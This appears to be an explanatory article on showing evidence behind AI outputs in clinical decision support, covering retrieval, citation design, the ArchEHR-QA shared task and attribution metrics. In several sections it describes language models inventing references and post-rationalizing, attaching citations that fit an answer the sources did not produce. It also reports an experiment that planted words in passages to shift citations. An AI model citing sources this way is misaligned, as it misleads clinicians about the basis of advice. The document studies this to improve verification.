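# Showing the evidence behind AI outputs in safety-critical decision support

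## What it means to show the evidence behind an AI output

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision by providing, for example, a warning, a risk estimate, a ranked list of diagnoses or a recommended action, but leaves the decision to that person. In hospitals, these systems combine a patient's data with stored medical knowledge. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic error, describes the aim as helping clinicians rather than replacing them. Similar software suggests routes to pilots and marks possible tumours on scans for radiologists.

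Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, call an industry safety-critical if a failure may cause death or serious injury, serious environmental damage, or harm to equipment or property. They reviewed research on how people work with AI in these industries and found that the AI's most common role was helping a person decide.

A recommendation shown alone gives its user nothing to check. Many systems therefore display something beside it, such as a laboratory result, a page of a manual, a sensor trace, or the records of a few earlier patients. Each of these items is a source, and a source-linked explanation accounts for an output by pointing to particular sources. This category is narrower than explanation in general. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from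 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as the "evidence, support, or reasoning" related to a system's output or process. The statement that a model gives great weight to age would meet that definition, but it is not source-linked because it points to no record of the patient being treated. The definition also sets no standard of quality. An explanation can meet it and still be wrong or unintelligible, and the report addresses those problems through separate principles.

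### The software that produces the outputs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by repeating that prediction, adding one piece at a time. Training produces a set of numbers, often many billions of them, rather than a library of documents, so an answer based only on those numbers has no source that a reader could open. The model can still write a reference on request, because it generates references the same way it generates any other text. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI health information, cites bibliographic audits that found inaccurate and invented references.

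In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, and a language model writes its answer with those passages in its input, often citing a source for each statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a simple version. They split each collection into passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and used a word-matching search to pick five passages for each question. Their prompt told the model to answer only from those five, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. Such a prompt can't guarantee that the model follows it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may answer from what it learned in training and then add a citation that merely fits.

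A risk-prediction model takes a fixed set of measurements and returns the probability of some event, such as a patient's death, hospital admission or fall. Clinicians in *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals* said they would like a tool to estimate these three outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest forms, the model multiplies each measurement by a weight fixed in training, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Newer models replace the weighted sum with chains of calculation too long for anyone to follow by eye. Both kinds of model output a number without citations, and the obvious candidates to show as evidence are the input measurements.

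According to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, most clinical decision support still consists of rule-based expert systems, which apply human-written rules and display alerts.

### Records, readings and past cases

The sources on such a display fall into three kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

Records and documents include clinical notes, prescriptions, protocols, maintenance manuals and intelligence reports. Because they consist of statements, a reader can compare their wording directly with the output. But the sentence a system quotes leaves out much of the information that determines the source's value. A protocol that the hospital withdrew last year, for example, reads just like the one in force. Peng and Feng list the details a reader needs to appraise a medical source, including its date, the population it covers, the study design, its guideline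 status and any retraction.

A sensor reading is a value that an instrument produced at a certain moment, such as a heart rate, a cabin pressure, or the potassium in a blood sample. It supports a conclusion only if there is a limit or a model to interpret it and the measurement went well. Salvagno, Demonte and Lippi (2019), in *A paradigmatic case of haemolysis and pseudohyperkalemia in blood gas analysis*, describe a man with asthma in Verona whose first blood sample showed potassium of 5.2 mmol/L, above the local range of 3.5 to 4.5 for whole blood. The analyser raised no alarm, but his physicians had not expected the value and drew a second sample, which gave a normal 4.6. The first syringe had lain in ice for about 15 minutes, and some blood cells had frozen, burst and leaked potassium. A screen that showed 5.2 would have matched the analyser's output exactly, even though the reading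 was misleading. Copying a reading into the patient's record doesn't make it more reliable either, because its reliability depends on how the sample was handled.

The remaining kind of evidence is a pattern, usually shown as a set of similar past cases, such as earlier patients, flights or equipment faults, sometimes taken from the model's training data. These cases support an output by analogy, so they are useful only to the extent that they resemble the present case in the features that matter. Two patients may match on age and diagnosis, but if one has failing kidneys, a dose that suited the other could harm that patient. In their systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) caution that explanation by example assumes the user can interpret the example correctly.

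### Four questions about a source

Peng and Feng suggest three things to ask of a source attached to a health answer: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's circumstances and intended action. Nobody has tested their wider framework, as they say themselves, but the distinctions hold up well without it. They leave out one matter that a safety engineer or an accident investigator would want to know, namely whether the source had any part in producing the output. With that added, there are four questions:

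1. Is the source real, and does the display reproduce it correctly?
2. Does it support the output?
3. Did it drive the output?
4. Is it enough to act on?

Evidence that is enough to act on has to be real and has to support the output. Apart from that, evidence can pass some tests and fail others in almost any combination, as some invented examples show. A chatbot gives the correct dose of a drug but cites a guideline that does not exist. Another system recommends a dose for a child and cites a real guideline that does not support it, because the guideline is for adults. A third reads a note that says "no history of penicillin allergy", misses the "no", and warns of an allergy. The note is real, the screen shows it accurately, and it caused the warning, but anyone who reads it will see that it contradicts the warning.

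In the reverse of the penicillin case, a source supports an output but did not influence it. This usually happens through what researchers call post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer first and then attaches a source to it. Such a citation can pass every check a reader is able to make.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) names the two relations, calling an attribution corroborative if the source supports the output and contributive if the source helped to cause it. The paper notes that corroboration does not depend on the model, because the same documents would support the same sentence equally well if a different model had produced it. Contribution is specific to one model, and the paper defines it by asking what the output would have been had the model trained without that source. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same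 counterfactual to passages in a model's input rather than to training data. A person can therefore judge corroboration by reading, but testing for contribution requires an experiment on the system.

Khan and Bhuyan gave five passages to an open model with seven billion parameters, small by present standards, and asked it who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of the model's answer into another of the passages, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there. Across four sets of questions, planting words in this way moved the citation for between 2.9 and 14.8 per cent of the cited sentences. The experiment shows that a citation can follow matching words, but not whether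 the model got Ledger's name from the passage about him or from its training.

Whether a source is enough to act on depends partly on the action and partly on what the screen leaves out. A loose reference may be enough to support the definition of a disease but far too little to support a change of medication. The evidentiary basis of an output is all the information a person would need to judge whether the output is warranted in the case at hand. The displayed sources may be only part of that basis, even if they meet whatever minimum regulators set.

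### Justifying, tracing and interpreting

People often confuse these questions because they use words such as "explainable" and "transparent" for all of them. Kuznietsov and colleagues criticize this in their driving review and offer definitions that distinguish the questions.

In the review's terms, a decision is *justifiable* if someone can explain why the output was good, without necessarily explaining how the system computed it. What counts as good depends on the field and the ethical framework the designers adopt. A system is *traceable* if an external auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output. One opaque component breaks the chain, and a system with no opaque components may still be too large for anyone to follow. A system is *interpretable* if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both the output and the causal process behind it. *Explainable*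 is a weaker term for a system that delivers an explanation along with its output, though the explanation may not match what caused the output.

If a self-driving car brakes hard at a crossing, showing that a pedestrian had stepped into the road is enough to justify the braking. To trace the decision, an auditor has to follow the camera image through the software that detects objects and the software that plans the car's movements, up to the brake command. If a neural network (a model whose calculations run through many layers of learned numbers) detects the objects, the trace is incomplete by the review's standard, however thorough the logs are before and after that step. If the planner is a short list of rules that an engineer can read, the planner is interpretable, but that doesn't explain how the software processed the camera image. If the car braked because of a shadow and the pedestrian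 was there by chance, the braking would still be justified, but the engineers would have a fault to find.

A source-linked explanation offers a justification for an output, but it explains how the system produced that output only if someone has shown that the source affected it. Scores that rank a model's inputs by importance are not enough to show this because, as the review notes, engineers can often change an "important" input without changing the prediction. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision for much the same reason. A system can reach a correct conclusion but describe its process wrongly, or accurately describe how it reached a wrong conclusion.

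Peng and Feng and the driving review apply different standards of traceability, which can mislead readers. Peng and Feng use "source traceability" to mean the ability to follow a claim back to its origin, supporting evidence, procedure and corrections. A retrieval system with good links and logs does well by that standard, but it is not traceable by the driving review's standard because a language model generates the answer from the retrieved passages.

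### The potassium case

This case is invented, but every element has a counterpart in ordinary practice. A patient on a hospital ward takes spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise the level of potassium in the blood. The ward's decision-support system displays advice to stop the drug. Below this, it cites a potassium reading of 6.2 mmol/L from that morning and a hospital protocol that sets the limit for stopping at 6.0. The screen does not show the laboratory's comment on the result, which said that the sample showed haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells.

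Red cells hold potassium at about 140 to 150 mmol/L, against 3.5 to 5.0 in the surrounding plasma, according to *Pseudonormokalemia case report*, so even a little leakage raises the plasma level considerably. The problem is not rare. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* mentions one emergency department where 32 per cent of all samples showed some haemolysis.

The advice itself is unremarkable. *Patterns of spironolactone management following hyperkalemia among hospitalized patients with heart failure* (Alshammari, Bahamdain and colleagues, 2026) covers 136 patients in one Saudi hospital who were taking spironolactone and had high potassium. Doctors stopped the drug in 79 of them, including 17 of the 19 whose level was above 5.5. Wrongly stopping or continuing the drug can harm the patient. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, but spironolactone reduced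 deaths in a large trial of patients with severe heart failure, and current recommendations warn against stopping such drugs unnecessarily.

The display answers the first two questions well. The laboratory did report 6.2 and the protocol's limit is 6.0, which, taken at face value, is good reason to stop the drug. The display fails on the fourth question. *Hyperkalaemia in CKD and diabetes* puts the false rise from a difficult blood draw, a tight tourniquet or slow processing at 0.5 to 1.0 mmol/L, which would place the true value between 5.2 and 5.7, under the protocol's limit. For the degree of haemolysis in the Verona sample, however, Salvagno and colleagues cite a rise of 0.1 to 0.6, which would place the true value between 5.6 and 6.1, on either side of the limit. Given the hidden comment, this reading cannot show whether the advice is right or wrong, and somebody should draw blood again.

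Real guidance allows for this. For potassium above 5.5, *Impact of Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in the Treatment of Heart Failure* lists assessing possible haemolysis first, and a flow chart from Britain's Renal Association (2020) includes a step to rule out falsely high readings. The limit of 6.0 is the invented hospital's. US heart-failure guidance uses 5.5, according to *How to Optimize Goal-Directed Medical Therapy (GDMT) in Patients with Heart Failure*, and under that limit a true value of 5.6 would still count against the drug.

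A doctor who opened both sources and checked every word and number would find no errors, because the problem is what the screen leaves out. The third question, whether the reading drove the advice, can't be answered yet because the screen doesn't show what kind of software produced the advice. If the system uses a fixed rule that compares the latest potassium value with the protocol's limit, the reading necessarily drove the advice. If a language model wrote the advice, it may have used the reading, or it may have relied on how often spironolactone is linked with high potassium in its training text and then added a number that fit.

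## Linking an output to records and documents

In the potassium case, the laboratory's comment about the damaged sample never reached the screen. It could have been lost when the hospital copied results into the system's database, when the software searched that database, or when the model wrote its output. A system that retrieves and cites documents works through a series of such steps, and each can lose or distort evidence.

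### From stored text to a cited sentence

The software first splits each document into passages and gives each one an identifier. The size of the passages limits how exact a citation can be. If the system cites whole pages, the reader has to hunt for the relevant line. Single sentences are quicker to check but often make little sense alone. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes a surgical note in which sentence 9 reads "Packed with dry gauze and covered w/DSD", and only sentence 8 identifies the wound. A system can cite a single sentence and still display the sentences around it.

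Each passage also needs a provenance record, a log of where the text came from, its version and time, and what anyone has done to it since. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) describes such a record for medical guidelines. The design stores each item's authors, publication date, source type and strength of evidence, and identifies a recommendation by its exact section and version. For each answer, the system would log the time, the user, the question, the patient data it accessed, the passages it retrieved and the steps that followed. It would also log every update to the collection, so an auditor could reconstruct what was available on the day of a disputed recommendation. To expose tampering, the design keeps a hash of each log entry on a ledger that only authorised institutions can join. The hash is a short code computed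 from the entry's text, and it changes if anyone alters that text.

The log can record what information the AI saw but not how the AI combined it, because the combining happens inside the language model. Alu and Oluwadare, who have not built this system, claim too much when they expect the log to show an auditor both.

When a question arrives, the retriever scores the stored passages against it. Keyword search does this by counting shared words. A common formula, BM25, adds up the following quantity for every word *w* in the question:

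IDF(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

*f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length divided by the average passage length, and *k* and *b* are constants the designer sets. IDF(*w*) is larger for words found in few passages, so "spironolactone" counts for much more than "patient". The fraction levels off as *f* grows, which prevents a passage from ranking first simply by repeating a word.

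Keyword search handles drug names and codes well but misses synonyms. When Soni and Demner-Fushman matched patients' questions to hospital notes, they found that a patient might write "pelvic" where a clinician had written "inferior perineal". They added standard diagnosis descriptions to both texts before searching. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the same vocabulary gap as a major obstacle to answering patients' questions from their records. Abbreviations cause the opposite problem, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

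The alternative is to search by embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The retriever compares the question's embedding **u** with a passage's embedding **v** by their cosine similarity, **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|), which equals 1 if the two point in the same direction. Embedding search can match "low blood pressure" with "hypotension", although the phrases share no words. It also tends to retrieve text that is on the same topic but doesn't help answer the question. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports a case in which the system found all the right sentences but added many about irrelevant procedures, and attributes this to broad similarity of meaning. Alu and Oluwadare propose running both kinds of search together.

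The system then limits how many passages it keeps, either by taking a fixed number or by setting a minimum score. A cut-off that works on one set of notes may give different results on another. In *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026) used 20 practice cases to choose a cut-off for an embedding search. The search found 55 per cent of the essential sentences in the practice cases and 81 per cent in the test cases, but a much larger share of what it selected in the test cases was irrelevant or only supplementary.

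The language model then writes its answer from the numbered passages. Because it generates citation markers like any other text, it can produce the wrong number or one that belongs to no passage. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) suspect that these errors occur because models learn to treat citation numbers as generic placeholders. They represent each marker inside the model as the average of the representations of the words in the document it cites, and train the model to select markers by similarity to that average. They report that citation quality on three sets of general questions was on average 5.8 per cent higher than with the best earlier method.

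Finally, ordinary software can check parts of the result. The system in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Irankhah and Fodeh, 2026) deletes any sentence number that does not occur in the patient's note. A program can also search the stored passage for the exact text of any quotation in the answer. This catches invented quotations but not misleading cuts. In the penicillin example, a simple text match would approve the quotation "history of penicillin allergy" even though the note reads "no history of penicillin allergy". Requiring the system to quote whole sentences is safer.

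### Three ways to attach the citations

A model can cite while it writes, write first and look for sources afterwards, or write from evidence that the system has already selected.

Citing while writing takes the least computation because the model produces the answer and its citation markers in one pass. Yu and colleagues point out that, without special training, this method depends on how well the model follows the prompt's formatting instructions. The typical failures are wrong or missing markers.

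Writing the answer first and finding sources afterwards adds a second stage, but the search then starts from a finished statement, which is easier to match to a record than an open question. This also works on text written by a person or by a model not trained to cite. However, the search will tend to find something that fits the statement. If the model wrote its answer without seeing the documents, every source attached later is a post-rationalization.

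Selecting evidence first gives the reader a short list to check and keeps unselected passages away from the model that writes the answer. But the model may still draw on its training, and it can't recover a passage that the selection step discarded. Selecting evidence with an embedding search takes little compute, whereas asking a large model to judge every sentence several times takes a lot.

Developers often mix these designs. Irankhah and Fodeh tried having the model write a draft with citations and then rewrite it using only the sentences it cited. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) had a model draft several cited answers, use those drafts to classify every sentence of the note, and write a final answer from the sentences it had classed as essential. They reasoned that identifying which sentences an existing answer relied on is easier than judging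 relevance in the abstract. The model can identify only the sentences an answer appears to rely on, because it compares texts and has no access to the process that produced the draft.

### The ArchEHR-QA shared task

ArchEHR-QA is a shared task, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same data. The task, which researchers at the US National Library of Medicine organise, tests whether a system can answer a patient's question from numbered sentences in hospital notes. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports that 29 teams entered the first edition. The 2026 edition scores four subtasks separately, which can show where systems fail.

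The questions are real posts from a public health forum, and the notes come from other people's anonymised intensive-care and emergency records. Soni and Demner-Fushman paired each post with a note that could answer it and changed small details, such as "mother" to "father", to make the two fit. Annotators, including licensed clinicians, then labelled every sentence of the note as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant.

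In one case, a relative asks why surgeons performed an emergency operation on a man's aorta. The first two sentences of the note report a ruptured aneurysm and its repair, and are essential to the answer. The third mentions two cardiac arrests during surgery and is supplementary. The remaining six are not relevant.

In the *evidence identification* subtask, a system receives the question and the note and must pick out the smallest set of note sentences needed to answer the question. In *evidence alignment*, it also receives a clinician's answer and must link each sentence of that answer to the note sentences that support it. The other two subtasks are rewording the patient's question and writing an answer of up to 75 words.

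The organisers score both evidence subtasks with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision *P* is the share of the system's selections that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the correct items that the system selected. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a system selects the first three sentences in the aneurysm case. Both essential sentences are among them, so recall is 1. The third sentence is supplementary, which the strict version of the score counts as an error, so precision is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't score well by selecting every sentence or only the one most likely to be essential. The figures below are percentages calculated from the pooled sentences of all the test cases.

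Soni and Demner-Fushman used 100 cases to compare the three citation designs, with three openly available models. These are the results for Llama 4, which scored highest of the three models:

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | 62.4 | 41.8 | 50.0 |
| Write first, then cite | 56.9 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Select evidence first | 59.2 | 32.8 | 42.2 |

Writing first scored higher with all three models, although by less than two points here. The poor result for selecting evidence first was due more to the selector than to the design. The selector was a small embedding model that ranked sentences by their similarity to the question, and the language model did not receive the sentences the selector rejected. Copying the top-ranked sentences up to the word limit, without a language model, achieved an F1 of 46.2, so the models also seem to have left out useful sentences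 that the selector had passed to them.

Selecting evidence before writing an answer worked better in 2026, with a stronger selector. In *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 classify the sentences of each note in five separate runs and kept those it classified as essential in at least three. Their system then wrote an answer. It ranked first in evidence identification, just ahead of the draft-first system of Arvan and colleagues, which used newer models. The two systems differed in too many ways to settle which design is better, but the result shows that selecting evidence first can compete.

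The test results of five teams, as precision / recall / F1, were:

| Team | Evidence identification (47 cases) | Evidence alignment (147 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Majeedi and colleagues | 60.2 / 67.6 / 63.7 | 84.3 / 73.7 / 78.6 |
| Arvan and colleagues | 59.3 / 67.0 / 62.9 | 83.6 / 76.3 / 79.8 |
| Irankhah and Fodeh | 52.3 / 75.7 / 61.9 | 83.3 / 77.7 / 80.4 |
| Yurt and colleagues | 37.9 / 80.7 / 51.6 | 79.7 / 70.6 / 74.8 |
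| *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* | 10th place | 88.0 / 75.9 / 81.5 |

The winning system for evidence identification missed about a third of the essential sentences. Of every 100 sentences it selected, about 60 were essential, 18 were supplementary and 22 were irrelevant. For comparison, Yurt and colleagues calculated that marking every sentence as relevant would earn an F1 of 44.1 on the practice cases.

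Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people. When clinicians reviewed the first set of relevance labels, they agreed with about 77 per cent of them. They most often changed labels from essential to supplementary, and the strict score depends on that distinction. A system with a perfect F1 would therefore have reproduced one group's judgement calls.

Alignment scores are higher because the task is easier. A clinician has already written the answer, so the system only has to find matching sentences. The second stage of a write-first design is similar, but a deployed system would have to find sources for its own answers, including any mistakes in them. A good score on clinicians' answers doesn't measure how often the system would attach a plausible source to a false statement.

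The test sets are too small to distinguish reliably between teams with similar scores. The 47 notes used for evidence identification contain 1,596 sentences. If about a quarter of them are essential, as in the earlier cases, the standard error of the winner's recall is roughly 2.3 percentage points, and probably more because sentences from the same note aren't independent. The top six teams were within 2.8 points of each other on F1. The teams had only 20 practice cases for tuning, and scores fell on the test. Arvan and colleagues' recall in evidence identification fell from 82 to 67 per cent, and Irankhah and Fodeh's alignment F1 fell from 88.8 to 80.4. Newer models have since outperformed those that the teams used, so the scores are not an upper limit on what is possible now.

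*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* reports that even the system that won the alignment subtask had difficulty when several sentences of a note jointly supported one claim, and that it gave incomplete citations. Arvan and colleagues instructed their model not to cite background in place of the sentence that states the fact, omit citations when two claims share a source, or cite a single sentence for a conclusion that no single sentence contains. Soni and Demner-Fushman read some of the 2025 answers. One correctly stated that doctors had given antibiotics for pneumonia, but attributed the decision to a chest X-ray showing low oxygen levels, which an X-ray can't show. Another stated that the note gave no particular order for taking the medicines, though the note contained instructions for gradually reducing a steroid. Some answers cited the right sentence but misreported it.

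Designers can miss less of the relevant evidence if they accept more irrelevant sentences. Irankhah and Fodeh ran several models on the practice cases and compared two ways of combining the models' selections. Keeping only the sentences that a majority chose gave a precision of 73 per cent and a recall of 42 per cent. Keeping every sentence that any model chose lowered precision to 65 per cent and raised recall to 64 per cent. For a clinician about to stop a drug, a missed warning usually matters more than an extra sentence, which favours the more inclusive rule, although extra sentences take time to read.

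Accuracy also takes computing time. Majeedi and colleagues estimate that their system calls the language model about 25 times per case to identify evidence, 6 times to write the answer and 15 to 25 times to align it. Yurt and colleagues instead ran their systems on Apple computers in their own office, with no outside service, because hospitals often can't send records elsewhere. Their systems scored less than seven points below the winner in alignment, but twelve points below in evidence identification.

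### Restricting where the system looks

The sentences in ArchEHR-QA all come from one patient's record, but a system that searches the open web may retrieve a blog as readily as a guideline. One remedy is to confine the search to a whitelist, a fixed list of sites.

Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this in neurology. They put 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines to three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant built on language models. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Each version answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only the websites of the academy and its journals. Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it, and a third resolved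 disagreements.

The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 78 per cent for the basic version, from 80 to 88 per cent for the middle one and from 81 to 89 per cent for the version designed for reasoning. It cut the basic version's share of wrong answers by about a third. For the two stronger versions, the share of wrong answers barely changed, so most of their gain came from answers that would otherwise have been partly right.

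These gains probably overstate what a whitelist would do elsewhere. The researchers derived the questions from guidelines on the same sites they restricted the search to, so they knew the answers were there. They acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with the same questions and European guidelines. But they note that they had reworded some questions and that OpenEvidence, a tool that searches a broader medical literature, scored a similar 82 per cent. That comparison makes it plausible that authoritative sources help in general, though OpenEvidence's score could also reflect the quality of the tool itself. The raters also judged whether the answers were correct, not whether each citation supported its sentence.

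A hospital still has good reason to restrict retrieval to a list of sites. The restriction is cheap and needs no retraining, and staff know which sources an answer could have come from. But somebody has to maintain the list, and a question that the listed sites don't cover may get a worse answer than before.

### Clinical products

OpenEvidence is one of several products that give clinicians cited answers, and it draws on a private index of biomedical literature. Masanneck and colleagues found no detailed technical information about how it works. Alu and Oluwadare describe an evaluation in which physicians rated its answers to primary-care cases as clear, relevant and well supported by citations. Masanneck and colleagues' test is stricter because the raters compared the content with guidelines. They also describe Prof. Valmed as the first retrieval-based language-model system to obtain European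 certification as a medical product, and they credit the certification to its traceable links to evidence.

Other products link their output to a record of a particular patient's care. An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. In some of these products, the clinician can select a sentence in the draft and open the part of the transcript it came from. The pipeline is the one described above, with times in the recording as identifiers. Unlike a guideline, the transcript is itself the output of a speech-recognition model, so it can contain transcription errors. If the model transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", the note and the transcript will both show the wrong dose, and only the audio can reveal the error. The transcript also has no passage to link to for anything the doctor noticed but didn't say aloud, such as a swollen ankle.

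Tools that summarise a patient's chart can link each statement to an entry in the record. This is fairly simple for structured entries, because FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, represents each laboratory result or prescription as a separate item with its own fields. Alu and Oluwadare caution that suppliers implement the standard differently, that fields are often incomplete, and that much of the important information is in free-text notes.

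ArchEHR-QA gives some idea of how well current methods link statements to such notes, but its task is easier than the one a tool would face in a hospital. The 2026 test excerpts average 34 sentences, and Soni and Demner-Fushman removed paragraphs that contained nothing relevant when they built the dataset. A patient with a long illness may have hundreds of notes, and a chart-summary tool has to find the right one before it can link a statement to it. The best system in the competition scored an F1 of 64 on the linking step alone.

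### When the record itself is wrong

Alu and Oluwadare concede that linking to a source doesn't make an answer correct if the evidence is outdated or biased.

Retrievers have trouble avoiding superseded guidelines because an old protocol and its replacement share most of their wording and score almost alike in either kind of search. A whitelist doesn't help if both versions are on the official site. If the provenance record holds the dates each version took effect and lapsed, the retriever can filter out old versions before scoring. This is more complicated than deleting them, but it keeps the text needed to reconstruct later what a doctor had seen.

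Clinicians often start a note by copying the previous day's and editing it, which can carry outdated statements forward. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's spironolactone on Monday, but the copied medication list still includes it through Friday. A retriever searching for the patient's current medications will find four or five notes that agree, and a summary citing all of them will look well supported even though they repeat one outdated statement. Software can detect the repetition by comparing the notes' wording and can show the reader the earliest note, but it has to check the prescriptions to find that the statement is out of date.

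Negation can disappear when the system splits text into passages. For example, a note may list "chest pain, fever, cough" under the heading "Patient denies". If the heading and the list end up in different passages, the list seems to report three symptoms that the patient denied. Arvan and colleagues told their model not to cite headings, since these usually state no fact. That is sensible for most headings, but not for this one, because it contains the negation. Storing each list item with its heading avoids the problem.

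An entry filed under the wrong patient passes every check in the pipeline. The identifier is valid, the quotation matches, the provenance record gives a real author and time, and the hash shows only that nobody has altered the entry since. A system might notice a conflict with other facts, such as a pregnancy test in a man's record, but a plausible potassium reading from the patient in the next bed would go unnoticed.

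If the system fails to retrieve a relevant passage, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. A doctor who sees no warning about the potassium sample can't tell whether the laboratory made no comment or the search failed to find it. The search could miss a comment that reads only "haemolysed +", because it shares no words with a question about potassium and spironolactone and may be too short for an embedding to represent well. Links that the hospital knows will matter shouldn't depend on search. A database can store the comment with the result it qualifies, and the display can always show the two together.

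## Checking whether a cited source supports the claim

The ArchEHR-QA scores depended on clinicians having already marked which sentences of each note were relevant. A system in daily use has no such marks to check against, so a person or a program has to split its output into separate claims and compare each one with the cited source to find out whether the citations support what it tells a doctor.

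### The test, one statement at a time

The tester first splits the output into statements that can each be true or false independently. "Stop spironolactone, because potassium was 6.2 this morning and kidney function is getting worse" contains a recommendation and two factual claims, and a potassium result can support only one of the claims. Each statement must also make sense alone. "It was 6.2" has to become "The patient's potassium on the morning of 3 March was 6.2 mmol/L", because otherwise a reading from another day might seem to support it.

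The tester then opens the source the output cites, even if a better one exists, and chooses one of four verdicts. Suppose the source is a protocol that reads "In adults, stop spironolactone if potassium exceeds 6.0 mmol/L."

- It *supports* the statement that adults should stop the drug above 6.0.
- It *partly supports* the statement that adults should stop the drug above 6.0 and have a new blood test within two hours, because it doesn't mention a new test.
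- It *contradicts* the statement that adults can stay on the drug up to 6.5.
- It *does not address* the statement that the drug can cause breast tenderness.

A contradiction means either the statement or the source is wrong. A statement that the source doesn't address may be correct and need only a different citation. Partial support often shows that the tester should have split the statement further.

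*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison into a formal standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s*, read as of time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters because a biography that gives George Harrison's date of death supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" only once 15 years have passed since that date.

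The hearer may do some reasoning to decide whether a source supports a statement. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. People differ in how much background knowledge they will supply. Rashkin and colleagues report moderate to high agreement among the annotators they trained, depending on the task.

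### Citation recall and citation precision

Comparing systems requires combining the verdicts on single statements. The usual method comes from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Each sentence of an answer counts as a statement, and a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a text fully supports it.

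*Citation recall* is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. A statement scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages together fully support it, and 0 otherwise.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the statements they are attached to. A citation scores 1 if its statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the statement's other citations support it without that passage.

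Here is an invented answer with four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Sources cited | Finding | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes spironolactone. | Prescription; physiotherapy note | The prescription supports it alone; the note doesn't mention the drug | 1 | 1; 0 |
| This morning's potassium was above the hospital's limit for that drug. | Laboratory result; protocol | The two support it only together | 1 | 1; 1 |
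| The patient's kidney function is stable. | Discharge letter | The letter doesn't mention the kidneys | 0 | 0 |
| The patient should stop the drug today. | None | Nothing to check | 0 | – |

Two of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 50 per cent. Three of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 60 per cent. The second statement needs both the laboratory result and the protocol to support it, so neither is irrelevant. The averages give every statement equal weight, although the doctor would act on the one without a citation.

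ALCE's citation measures differ from the precision and recall used in ArchEHR-QA, which compare a system's choices with the clinicians' choices. A system can reach perfect citation recall in ALCE while leaving out the most important fact in the record. Gao and colleagues got nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first retrieved passage and citing it, which is why ALCE also scores answers for correctness and fluency.

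Gao and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the precision rule. If one source supports a whole statement and another supports half of it, the rule counts the second source as irrelevant, though a reader might find it useful. If two sources each support the whole statement, the rule deliberately gives both a score of 1, since readers may want more than one source for medical advice.

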